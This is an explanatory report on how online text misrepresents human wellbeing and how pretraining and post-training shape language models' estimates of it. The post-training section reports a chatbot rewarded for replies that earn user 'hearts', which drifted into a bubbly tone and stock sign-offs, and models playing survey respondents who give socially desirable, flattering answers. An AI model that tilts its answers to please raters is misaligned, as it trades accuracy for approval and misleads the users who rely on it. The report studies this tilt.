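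Sharing can also influence which pages developers keep. Some quality filters treat pages that Reddit users have linked to as examples of good writing, and one study that Watson and colleagues review found that articles with negative titles spread further on Reddit.

### Posts by people in distress

Private individuals often write online because something is wrong. Someone kept awake by worry, for example, may go looking for a forum. On support forums for depression, debt or divorce, people who have those problems do most of the writing.

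A small calculation shows how far this can shift the record. Suppose that 8 per cent of a population is depressed, and that depressed people write about their mood ten times as often as everyone else. In a population of 100 people, the 8 who are depressed write 80 posts about their mood in the time that the other 92 write 92. As shares of the population, the sum is

0.08 × 10 / (0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 1) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.92) ≈ 0.47

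Depressed people make up 8 per cent of the population but write roughly 47 per cent of posts about mood, because they post about it ten times as often as other people. In general, the odds that a depressed person wrote a given post equal the odds that a person is depressed, multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' posting rates. Here, odds of 8 to 92 become 80 to 92.

The factor of ten is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

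| Posts about mood by a depressed person for each one by somebody else | Share of all posts about mood that depressed people write |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 30 | 72% |

A reader who could tell exactly which posts came from depressed people would still learn only the right-hand column. To calculate the true figure of 8 per cent, the reader would also need the ratio of posting rates, which differs between a support forum and a page that people's employers and relatives can see. Many people hide their low moods on the second kind of page, so the ratio there could well be below one, and the posts would then make depression look rarer than it is.

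### Positive words and flattering accounts

Counts of individual words point in the opposite direction from the evidence on news. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) tested the Pollyanna hypothesis, an old idea in psychology that people everywhere use more positive words than negative ones. They assembled 24 collections of text in 10 languages, including books, tweets, web pages, film subtitles, song lyrics and the *New York Times*, and took about 10,000 of the most common words in each language. They paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest). Each word received 50 ratings, for a total of about five million.

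In all 24 collections, the median word scored above 5. Web pages in Spanish had the highest median and Chinese books the lowest. The surplus of positive words was almost as large among rarer words as among the most common ones. The average happiness score typically fell by only about 0.1 points for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking.

The finding is about vocabulary and is weaker evidence about the mood of whole texts. The raters saw each word alone, so "happy" gets the same score whether the writer wrote "happy" or "not happy". In a preprint of the paper, Dodds and colleagues warned that their result does not mean every text leans positive. They scored *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* passage by passage and found that some passages fell clearly below neutral and both novels end with low scores.

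Flattering self-presentation probably adds to the surplus of positive posts on social media, where people write under their own names for an audience they know. The psychologist Alexander Jordan told Medical Xpress (2010) that his research began when friends got upset reading about the apparently "perfect" lives of their peers on Facebook. In the resulting paper, *Misery has more company than people think* (Jordan, Monin and colleagues, 2011), participants said they kept their negative emotions more private than their positive ones. Watson and colleagues, whose own results concern bad news, also cite research showing that social media posts lean positive overall.

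Companies have a simpler motive, which is to sell. A mattress seller writes about deep sleep and happy couples and leaves out the customers who still lie awake. Product pages made up more of the web collection that Wettig and colleagues sorted than news articles did. Marketing text repeatedly puts words such as "family", "home" and "relax" next to words of praise, though most of it doesn't report on anyone's life.

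### Positive words about bad events

Text can contain more positive words than negative ones and still report more bad events than good ones. For example, the sentence "My wonderful husband, the love of my life, died on Sunday" has more positive words than negative ones, but it reports a terrible loss.

In the imaginary town described earlier, 10 per cent of people had a bad day, but 20 of the 29 posts described one. The same example can illustrate this point for a whole collection of posts. Suppose each post about a bad day contains three positive words and four negative ones, and each post about an ordinary day contains five positive words and one negative one.

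| | Posts | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad days | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Ordinary days | 9 | 45 | 9 |
| Total | 29 | 105 | 89 |

Someone who counted the words in the town's writing would find it cheerful, even though counting the events would make bad days seem about seven times as common as they are. Real headlines from Upworthy show a similar combination. Robertson and colleagues found that negative words won more clicks, but positive words were slightly more common, at 2.83 per cent of all words against 2.62 per cent.

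A median rating above 5, the midpoint of the scale, shows that common words are more pleasant than neutral, but it doesn't show that writing is more pleasant than life. Most people in most countries say they are happy. If their lives are as good as they report, an accurate record would contain more positive words than negative ones, and the surplus Dodds and colleagues found could be too large, too small or about right.

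### How people misjudge each other's happiness

People also form their impressions of strangers' lives partly from news and posts, so their mistakes may hint at how the same material could mislead a language model. The comparison is imperfect because people also know their own feelings and meet other people.

In 2016 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 40 countries to guess what share of people in their country would call themselves "very happy" or "rather happy". Ipsos' *Perceptions Are Not Reality* reports an average guess of 44 per cent, compared with an average of 86 per cent in the surveys Ipsos used as its benchmark. The benchmark was 90 per cent for both the United States and South Korea, but Americans guessed 49 per cent and South Koreans guessed 24 per cent. The average guess was too low in every country. According to Our World in Data's *Collective pessimism and our inability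 to guess the happiness of others* (2017), the highest average guess was 60 per cent, in Canada and Norway, and the lowest benchmark was 69 per cent, in Hungary.

Some of this gap may have little to do with happiness. In the same survey, people guessed too low on home ownership (49 per cent against an actual 68) and too high on health spending (21 per cent of national income against an actual 8), which suggests that people guess closer to the middle of the scale when they are unsure. But this tendency alone could not explain an average guess of 44 per cent when the actual figure was 86, because it would not pull the average below about 50.

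The 90 per cent benchmark is also open to question. It came largely from the World Values Survey, and Ipsos' own polls give lower figures. In *Global attitudes to happiness and quality of life*, 76 per cent of Americans described themselves as happy in late 2021 and 69 per cent in 2025. The difference may partly reflect a real decline and partly differences in method. If the true American figure in 2016 was nearer 70 per cent, the guess of 49 per cent was still too low, but by about 20 points instead of 41.

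Jordan and colleagues found what looks like the opposite error. They asked people how common various emotional experiences were among their peers and compared the guesses with the peers' own reports. Participants underestimated how many of their peers had been through common negative experiences, but did not underestimate this for positive ones. In another of their studies, participants underestimated negative emotions and overestimated positive ones even in people they knew well, partly because those people had hidden how they felt.

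The participants knew that they hid their own bad moods, yet apparently failed to allow for others doing the same. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports the researchers' explanation that people judging somebody else's behaviour give too little weight to the situation, such as a party where everyone is expected to smile. The researchers also suggest that tragedies are popular because fiction shows the suffering that people normally hide. Novels may therefore contain some of the private misery missing from their readers' social media pages.

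The findings of Ipsos and of Jordan and colleagues can both be right, because Ipsos asked about overall happiness and Jordan and colleagues asked about particular experiences. A person can be "rather happy" and still have cried last week. Somebody could therefore underestimate both how many people in the country are happy, guessing 44 per cent, and how many of their friends have recently felt lonely, guessing 30 per cent when the figure is 50 per cent.

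The studies by Jordan and colleagues and the Ipsos survey also asked people to judge different groups. Participants in the studies thought of peers, whom they see at parties and in flattering photographs. Ipsos respondents judged a whole nation, most of which they know only through the news. Our World in Data suggests a related explanation, that people tend to think well of themselves but badly of people they don't know. Exposure to news is a plausible cause of the low guesses, but no study described here tested it.

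People can also misjudge how strongly someone else feels. In *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception* (Genzer, Rubin and colleagues, 2025), 201 Americans read 20 short written accounts of real experiences, all negative or neutral, and rated the writers' emotions. They rated the negative emotions about half a standard deviation more intense than the writers had, but made no reliable error about positive emotions. When 1,219 Israelis watched videos of people telling emotional stories, they also overestimated negative emotions, and positive ones only slightly.

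This experiment is closer than the others to a language model's situation, because the readers had only the text. Its result depends on the writers' own ratings being accurate, and the writers may have understated their distress. If they did not, people who read about a stranger's bad day overestimate how bad it was.

*The Complex Misestimation of Others' Emotions* (2025) replicated two of the studies by Jordan and colleagues and found that participants both underestimated how many people had emotional experiences and overestimated how intense those experiences were. One would expect roughly this pattern if people seldom see others' distress and remember mainly the dramatic cases.

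### Why the direction depends on the source and the question

Different kinds of online text skew the picture of wellbeing in different directions, so a developer can't correct for them all with a single adjustment. News reports make disasters and crimes look more common than they are. Support forums do the same for the problems they deal with, while personal pages and advertising make life look smoother than it is. The balance in a training collection depends on how much of each source the developer keeps. The DCLM-fasttext filter, for example, more than halved the shares of both news and product pages. That removed a lot of both bad news and sales talk, so these reductions alone don't show whether the remaining text was gloomier or more cheerful than before.

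The same source can also mislead in different directions on different questions. Imagine a forum for people with depression whose members stop posting when they recover. A reader who relied on it would overestimate how many people are depressed and underestimate how many depressed people recover. But if recovered members returned to post in a popular section for success stories, while those who had given up stayed silent, the reader could overestimate how many recover instead.

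## How online text compares with wellbeing surveys

Some kinds of online text make life look worse than it is and others make it look better. To test how well the mixture reflects wellbeing, researchers compare what people in a place post with how people there answer surveys. One of the most detailed comparisons, by Jaidka and colleagues, covers 1,208 US counties from 2009 to 2015. It uses 1.29 billion tweets by 5.7 million users, according to Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*. The survey answers came from telephone interviews by the polling company Gallup, which asked the ladder question and whether people had felt happiness, worry or sadness during much of the previous day.

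### Word counts that pointed the wrong way

The simplest way to estimate a county's wellbeing from its tweets is to count emotion words. LIWC, a program psychologists often use for this, has a list of positive emotion words, and a county's score is the share of the words in its tweets that are on the list. LabMT instead weights each word by the happiness ratings Dodds and colleagues collected.

Jaidka and colleagues found that counties whose online text scored as more positive tended to have less satisfied residents, the reverse of what one would expect. The correlation with life satisfaction was −0.21 for LIWC's positive words and −0.27 for LabMT. Counties that used more of LIWC's negative words were also less satisfied, as expected, with a correlation of −0.32.

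A few very common words caused much of the trouble. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC counted, and all three were more common in less satisfied counties. "Lol" can mark flirting, irony or sympathy as well as amusement, so it is a poor sign of happiness. Jaidka and colleagues removed the three words from both lists, along with 12 pronouns such as "me" and "you" from LabMT, and calculated the correlations again:

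| Word list | Life satisfaction | Happiness yesterday | Sadness yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive words | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| LIWC after the removal | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| LabMT | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| LabMT after the removal | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The shorter lists no longer pointed the wrong way, but they were still nearly useless for estimating life satisfaction.

The misleading words were most common in the South and Southeast, and their use varied with income and education. "Love" had a correlation of −0.34 with life satisfaction across all counties, but only −0.03 after Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education. Some negative words misled in the opposite direction. Raters found "taxes" and "mortgage" unpleasant, but people in prosperous counties write them more often, and complaints about a mortgage come from people who have bought a house.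 The word counts therefore reflected regional and class differences in how people write.

### Models trained on survey answers

Researchers can use a program to learn which words are most common in counties with satisfied residents, rather than deciding in advance which words indicate happiness. Jaidka and colleagues measured how much each county's tweets used each of 2,000 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. They trained a model on nine tenths of the counties and used it to predict the survey results for the remaining tenth, then repeated this until every county had a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its results. The correlation between the predictions and the survey results ranged from 0.51 to 0.64, depending on the question.

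The figure for life satisfaction was 0.62, which means that the predictions accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation between counties (0.62 squared). But a model with no tweets at all, only an index of each county's income and education, did almost as well:

| Survey question | Size of correlation, income and education only | Tweets only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
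| Happiness yesterday | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Worry yesterday | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Sadness yesterday | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Tweets also predicted the income and education index, at 0.85. Much of their success in predicting life satisfaction may therefore come from vocabulary that identifies rich counties. But tweets added a good deal of information beyond income and education about people's feelings the previous day, especially worry.

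The review by Kjell and colleagues in the World Happiness Report describes similar progress with a different survey, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. As methods improved, the correlation between county life satisfaction in that survey and predictions from Twitter rose from 0.37 to 0.54, compared with 0.35 for income alone. One improvement was to average each user's posts before averaging the users in a county, so that a person who posts constantly counts no more than anyone else.

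Studies outside American counties have had mixed results. The review includes a Turkish study of 35 million tweets, which found no significant correlation between word-list scores and a survey of the country's provinces. It also includes a Facebook index for which reported life satisfaction was higher in months with more negative words, with a correlation of 0.72.

Online text matched survey answers much better for day-to-day mood in Austria. Readers of the newspaper *Der Standard* rated their previous day's mood, and over 20 days their average rating correlated at 0.93 with the mood of posts on the paper's own forums. Tweets by Austrians in general correlated with the ratings at 0.63. The forum posts probably matched better partly because they and the ratings came from the same newspaper's readers.

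### The effect of who posts

Neither Twitter users nor the people who answer Gallup's calls are representative of the public. In the average county, 25 per cent of adults had a university degree, compared with 39 per cent of Gallup's respondents and an estimated 42 per cent of the Twitter users. People aged 55 or over made up 38 per cent of adults but 53 per cent of Gallup's respondents.

Jaidka and colleagues therefore reweighted both samples to match the census on age, gender, income and education. If graduates make up 40 per cent of a sample but 20 per cent of the county, for example, each graduate gets a weight of one half. This barely changed the results. The correlation with life satisfaction went from −0.21 to −0.24 for LIWC's positive words and from 0.62 to 0.59 for the model trained on survey answers. So the fact that Twitter users are unusually young or educated does not explain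 why the word lists failed.

This is good evidence that the demographic make-up of the users was not the main problem in that comparison, but it has limits. Programs had to guess users' demographics from the language of their tweets. The guesses were right for 92 per cent of users on gender but for only 62 per cent on education, which had just two categories. Reweighting also cannot correct for differences in wellbeing between people of the same age, gender, income and education. If lonely young graduates tweet more than contented ones, giving all young graduates less weight will not change the ratio between the two groups. The benefit of reweighting may also depend on the data, since Kjell and colleagues report that it made predictions more accurate in other work.

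### Predictions for single people

Posts are a much weaker guide to the wellbeing of the person who wrote them. Jaidka and colleagues recruited 2,321 American Facebook users who answered the same wellbeing questions and shared at least 100 posts each. The share of LIWC's positive words in a person's posts correlated at only 0.04 with their life satisfaction. Predictions from a model trained on the participants' answers correlated at 0.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction. A simple count of negative words had an equally strong correlation, at −0.26.

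Other studies have found stronger links. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, predicted life satisfaction from Facebook posts with a correlation of 0.36. *Sensing Psychological Well-being Using Social Media Language* reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.54 among 1,427 people, but for six dimensions of psychological wellbeing, a broader concept than life satisfaction. Even a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation unexplained.

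A county's average wellbeing is easier to predict from online text than one person's because individual habits, such as joking through a divorce or complaining through a good year, largely cancel out across thousands of users. The average then reflects what residents share, such as the local level of income. A program can therefore distinguish satisfied counties from dissatisfied ones fairly well and still be unable to tell which of two neighbours is content.

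### Rural satisfaction and urban happiness

Life satisfaction and everyday happiness can also diverge in text, as they do in surveys of the unemployed. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (Iacus and Porro, 2025) compared the two across American counties using an archive of 2.6 billion tweets. Expressed life satisfaction rose steadily from the most urban counties to the most rural, while expressed happiness fell. The correlation between the two scores across counties also fell, from 0.81 in 2014 to 0.44 in 2022.

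*The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (Iacus, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scores were calculated. A small language model labelled each tweet on dozens of aspects of wellbeing. It rated each aspect that a tweet expressed as "low", "medium" or "high", which counted as −1, 0.5 and 1. A county's score for each aspect was the average over only the tweets that expressed it.

These labels are looser than a survey question. In one example used to train the model, somebody complained that they would not sleep for the rest of the week. The correct answer included "low" for happiness, and also for life satisfaction, hope and belonging to society. A person who wrote that could still place their life at 8 on the ladder. Iacus and Porro therefore present their results as patterns in what people express. They did not check the rural and urban scores against a survey of the same counties,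 so rural people may be more satisfied, or they may just write about their lives differently.

*Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compares scores from 277 million tweets with the World Values Survey in 30 countries. The tweet scores for happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression and anxiety agreed almost perfectly with one another, so countries with happier tweets also had less depressed ones. But a score combining them had a correlation of only 0.25 with the survey's wellbeing score (95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.58), so there may be no link at all. The correlation for religious belief was higher, at 0.58, perhaps partly because the tweet and survey measures of religion were closer in content. For wellbeing, the tweet score included depression and anxiety, while the survey score combined happiness, satisfaction and a sense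 of control over one's life.

### How a high correlation can hide a wrong average

Even a perfect correlation would not show that text gives the right level of wellbeing. A constant error leaves a correlation unchanged, and so does multiplying every text score by the same positive number. In this invented example, both text estimates have a correlation of 1 with the survey:

| County | Survey average | Text estimate A | Text estimate B |
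|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Middle | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| South | 7.2 | 5.2 | 7.0 |

Estimate A is two points too low everywhere. Estimate B makes the differences between counties ten times as large as they are.

Average ratings on the ladder varied little across the 1,208 counties, with a mean of 6.97 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the tweets in every county made life look one point worse than people reported, the error would be about six times that standard deviation, but it would not change the correlation between the tweet-based estimates and the survey scores.

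A model trained on survey answers will usually get the average about right, because its training data contains the correct average. Its accuracy shows that language varies with wellbeing, but not what level of wellbeing a reader would infer from the language alone. Scores like those of Iacus and Porro don't establish the level either, because they depend on the number assigned to each category. A county where half the relevant tweets are "low" (−1) and half are "medium" (0.5) scores −0.25, but it would score 0 if "medium" counted as 1.

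Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches, tracked the rises and falls in cases but got the level wrong. It could detect an outbreak up to a week before the official reports, but in 2013 its estimates were nearly double the number of cases that health services recorded. Kjell and colleagues attribute the overestimate partly to the system's inability to distinguish people who were ill from people who were worried about an epidemic in the news. Posts that mention depression pose the same problem, because many of their authors are not describing themselves.

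### Weaknesses of the surveys

Surveys are also biased, although all these comparisons treat them as the correct answer. They miss some people. Gallup had at least 300 interviews in only 1,228 of America's 3,142 counties, and most of the counties with fewer were rural. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text* lists low response rates among the main limits of traditional surveys. Meng's formula also applies to surveys. If contented people are even slightly more willing to talk to a pollster, a survey with a million respondents will still make the country look too contented.

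People who do respond may not be frank. Participants in the studies by Jordan and colleagues hid their bad moods from their friends, so they might well hide them from an interviewer too. The tendency to give answers that make a good impression, which researchers call social desirability, can vary between groups. American conservatives report being happier than liberals, but Wojcik and colleagues, cited by Iacus and Porro, found that much of the gap came from conservatives' stronger tendency to describe themselves favourably. Conservatives didn't seem happier in their language or facial expressions, and sometimes liberals did, so text may have been a better guide to their happiness than survey answers.

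The way a survey is conducted may also affect its results. The Facebook users whom Jaidka and colleagues recruited answered the ladder question online, without an interviewer, and averaged 6.04. People Gallup interviewed by telephone averaged 6.97, perhaps because people are reluctant to tell a stranger that their life is going badly. But the two groups differed in other ways. The Facebook users were 38 years old on average, 62 per cent of them were women, and all had agreed to share their posts. It's therefore unclear how much of the 0.93-point gap was due to the interviewer.

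Comparing countries is also difficult because people use rating scales differently. Suppose residents of two countries feel equally good about their lives, but in one of them choosing 9 or 10 seems boastful, so people who would otherwise do so choose 8. That country will have a lower average, and a text measure that correctly showed no difference would appear to be wrong. In their 30-country study, Iacus and colleagues warn that such habits, translation, and different readings of the same question could affect their country rankings, and that their data could not separate these effects from real differences in wellbeing.

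Culture also affects what people write. Jaidka and colleagues note that Asian Americans tend to value calm feelings over excited ones, so a measure that relies on emotion words may underestimate their wellbeing.

### When a gap counts against the text

A disagreement between text and survey is strong evidence against the text when other information supports the survey. The reversed word counts are the clearest example. Counties with more of LIWC's positive words also had more people in fair or poor health (a correlation of 0.37) and higher death rates (0.26). For LabMT, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.32. Death rates do not depend on how people answer questions, and it is hard to believe that people in the sicker counties were more satisfied but told Gallup they were less so.

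The weak results for individual Facebook users also point to a problem with the text. The same people supplied the posts and the survey answers, so differences between the samples can't explain the weakness. Some of it must still come from the survey, since a person's answer to a single question varies with day and mood. But the correlation of 0.04 for positive words is too low to be explained mainly by that variation, given that negative words from the same people reached −0.26.

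A gap between online text and survey results is much weaker evidence of skew when the two measure different things. If the tweets from a city are cheerful and its residents report low life satisfaction, both can be accurate, as the studies of unemployment showed. Differences in timing can also explain a gap. Fieldwork for surveys such as the World Values Survey usually lasts a month or two in each country, while tweets accumulate all year, so an economic shock in autumn may appear in one and not the other.

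When a text-based estimate of average wellbeing differs from survey results, a large gap is stronger evidence of error in the text than a small one. The two American groups who answered the same ladder question were nearly a point apart, and a text-based estimate of 6.5 would fall between their averages. An estimate of 4 would be more than two points below both, so the error would more likely come from the text than from the surveys.

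## How skewed text becomes a model's estimate

A model trained on gloomy text will not necessarily give gloomy estimates, because its training data also includes survey results and health statistics. Its answer depends on which kind of text it draws on for a given question.

### Which texts a question calls up

During pretraining, a model predicts better if it can identify the kind of text it is continuing, because different words tend to follow "lonely" in a poem, a forum post and a survey report. A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a collection has two kinds of passage that give the share of adults who are depressed. Health reports give 8 per cent, while forum users guess 50 per cent, and the forum passages are 20 times as common.

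Now someone gives the model the words "According to the national health survey, the share of adults with depression is". If this wording is 1,000 times as typical of reports as of forum posts, the odds that the passage comes from a report are

1/20 × 1,000 = 50 to 1

and the model's average answer will be (50 × 8 + 1 × 50) / 51, or about 8.8 per cent. If the wording is equally typical of both, the odds stay at 1 to 20 and the average answer will be (1 × 8 + 20 × 50) / 21, or 48 per cent. The training text is the same in both cases, but one answer is nearly right and the other is six times too high. Real models don't sort their training text into two piles like this, but the next-token objective rewards them for using such cues.

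Whether a gloomy answer is an error also depends on the task. If a model continues a post on a depression forum, a sad continuation is a good prediction, even if few people are sad. If it states how common depression is, it can draw on published figures. Playing a survey respondent is harder, because the model has to give one person's answer each time, and over hundreds of runs each answer must come up as often as it does among real people.

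*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the last two tasks using 59 economic questions from a 2019 American survey. The study tested three models, each in a base and a post-trained version. In one task the model gave interview answers as a participant, and in the other it stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The error below is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real survey.

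| Model | Error when playing respondents | Error when stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo-3-32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |

Post-training made all three models much worse at playing respondents, mainly because their answers became too alike, but it made two of them better at stating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger commercial model, had the lowest error on that task, at 0.142.

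The base models were not accurate either. Their error was about the same as the 0.271 that would result from giving every option an equal share, although they did better on a second measure that penalises near misses less. They also shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70 per cent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. If this carried over to life satisfaction, the gap of 1.4 points between employed and unemployed people in Britain would become about 1.0 in a base model and 2.8 in a post-trained one.

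*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that models match surveys better when they state a distribution of answers than when they give single answers. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the mismatch with the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, was 0.011 to 0.023 for stated distributions and 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers. The gap was wider on the World Values Survey.

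Weak evidence suggests that models do not simply recall published survey results. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models for the published answers to General Social Survey questions from 2022, and told them to reply only if they recalled the figures. Every run produced a reply that the model did not recall them. The evidence is weak because a model's report about its own memory may be wrong, and training on survey results could improve its estimates even if it cannot recite them.

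### Post-training as a second source of tilt

Post-training could also skew a model's picture of wellbeing, because raters often like warm responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the main post-training method, treats style as central to what this training changes.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct case at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a program to predict which replies would earn a heart, then rewarded a language model for replies the program rated likely to earn one, alongside its usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on this reward got 28 per cent more hearts than the version trained without it. When the researchers read the replies,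 the most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Too much weight on the reward also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

A cheerful assistant can still report the correct rate of depression. But post-training changes models' answers to questionnaires as well as their manner. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of four models on three traits: agreeableness, benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare. Scores rose after post-training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the answer scale.

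Models playing survey respondents also give flattering answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), 33.2 per cent of real people said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 79.7 per cent of respondents played by Gemini and 88.6 per cent of those played by GPT-5-mini. The paper notes that this fits a post-training tilt towards socially desirable answers, but that its design cannot establish the cause. If the same tilt affected answers about wellbeing, simulated people would probably report too little distress, because admitting to distress is rarely the socially desirable answer.

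But post-training does not always make models more cheerful. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) found that training on human feedback reduced the variation in the sentiment of summaries by 30 to 40 per cent, moving them towards neutral. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a forum summary of the paper, post-training strengthened "broody" and "reflective" and weakened "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". *Whose Norms?* (2026) looked at whether models put personal preferences or cultural norms first, and found that post-training moved model families in different directions.

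The effect may also depend on whether the text names a group or only hints at it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews a study in which models showed little racial prejudice when the text named a person's race, but a good deal when only the person's use of African American English indicated it. Similarly, a model could answer a direct question about a group's wellbeing carefully and still rely on a stereotype when someone from that group asks for advice.

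### How models rate money won and lost

If an error already appears in a base model, post-training cannot be its only source. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, made such a check. They told models that they had won or lost between £0.20 and £12 on a gamble with even odds, and asked how that would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Each amount came in a separate prompt, so that the model could not compare it with others. They fitted the curve

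rating = β × amount^ρ

separately to gains and losses, treating the rating of a loss as negative. β is the strength of feeling about £1, and ρ shows how quickly feeling grows with the amount. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, β was 18.4 for gains and 15.3 for losses. With its fitted values of ρ, 0.20 and 0.17, the ratings for £10 come to about +29 and −23.

Eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. The ninth did so only for amounts above about £2. People who did the same task in an earlier study rated gains and losses about equally.

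The prompts cast the model as a participant in the study and asked about its own feelings. They did not ask it to predict how a user would feel, so the result doesn't show that models misjudge human reactions to money. Marks and Vollberg suggest testing that separately.

They propose two explanations for the extra weight on gains. Post-training may favour positive language, or the models may have picked up the surplus of positive words in human writing. To separate the two, they used data from a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found the same pattern, with β at 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. This suggests the asymmetry comes at least partly from pretraining.

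Marks and Vollberg call this finding preliminary, for good reasons. It rests on one base model, which the provider withdrew before the main study. The data came from earlier prompts that had formatting mistakes and omitted the odds. Only 62 per cent of the simulated participants showed the asymmetry. The prompt was also laid out like a conversation with an assistant. Since the web now contains many such conversations, the base model may have been imitating a post-trained chatbot.

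The asymmetry also depended on how the researchers asked. In a second version of the task, two of the post-trained models rated all the amounts in one prompt. The gap between gains and losses disappeared for GPT-5 nano (β of 1.6 for both) and reversed for Kimi K2.5 (4.6 for gains, 5.9 for losses). In a third version, the models rated the amounts one at a time but could see their earlier ratings. GPT-5 nano still rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss, but it rated losses above about £10 more strongly than equal gains. When the models chose between gambles and sure amounts, the extra weight on gains largely disappeared. All of these results together are hard to explain by a fixed belief, learned from positive text, that gains matter more.

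### Retold stories and yes-or-no answers

An older experiment found a tilt towards the negative. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had the January 2023 version of ChatGPT summarise a story, then summarise its own summary, then summarise the result once more. One story, about a young woman flying to Australia, included positive events, such as her move up to business class, and negative ones, such as sitting near a man with a bad cold.

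The share of negative details kept in the summaries was about 12 percentage points higher than the share of positive ones. The summaries also mostly turned the story's ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, into something bad, such as a theft. In a separate test with consumer reports, statements about possible injuries were retained far more often than other statements. People had shown the same tendencies in earlier studies.

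Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that negative content is widespread in the training data. This is plausible, because people readily click on and share bad news, but the experiment didn't test it. ChatGPT had already been through post-training, and the researchers had no base version to compare it with. Keeping a warning about injuries may also be good summarising. The study measured which events ChatGPT kept in a story. That selection could be skewed even if ChatGPT correctly estimated how often such events happen.

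Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains, with 50 retellings. They found no clear difference between the base and post-trained versions of two models in how positive the text became. They suggest that the base models may already have been close to human preferences, possibly because developers had selected their training text.

Even the format of an answer can produce a tilt. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to judge 213 news headlines that people had already rated. On a scale from 1 to 6, the models' ratings showed no consistent bias compared with the human ones. When the models had to choose between positive and negative, they chose negative more often:

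| Answer format | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6, split at the midpoint | 39.9% |
| The letters K and L for positive and negative | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?", yes or no | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?", yes or no | 59.3% |

The last row reverses the pattern because the models also tended to answer "No", whatever the question. That tendency can't explain the second row, where neither letter has a meaning of its own. The evidence for the negative tilt is not strong, because the 95 per cent interval around its estimated size of −0.885 on the study's scale runs from −1.735 to −0.023 and only just excludes zero.

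The models and headlines were the same in all four rows, so differences in training text cannot explain why the results ranged from 23 to 59 per cent. A researcher who asks a model "Are most people satisfied with their lives?" could therefore get a more negative answer than one who asks for an average from 0 to 10. It makes sense to check whether an error persists in a different format before attributing it to skewed text.

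### Comparing base and post-trained versions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the easiest way to investigate where an error comes from, but developers of the leading commercial models rarely release the base versions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, went further and swapped the later training between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained some copies of each model on its own set of example instructions and answers, and other copies on the other model's set. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

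Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 on a measure of how cleanly they separate, where 1 is perfect, and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so even models with the same pretraining differed a good deal. The two pretrained models differed in design as well as training text, so the experiment cannot show that the text was responsible. The later training used example answers, so the experiment also did not test rewards for pleasing people, which seem the most likely source of a tilt towards cheerfulness.

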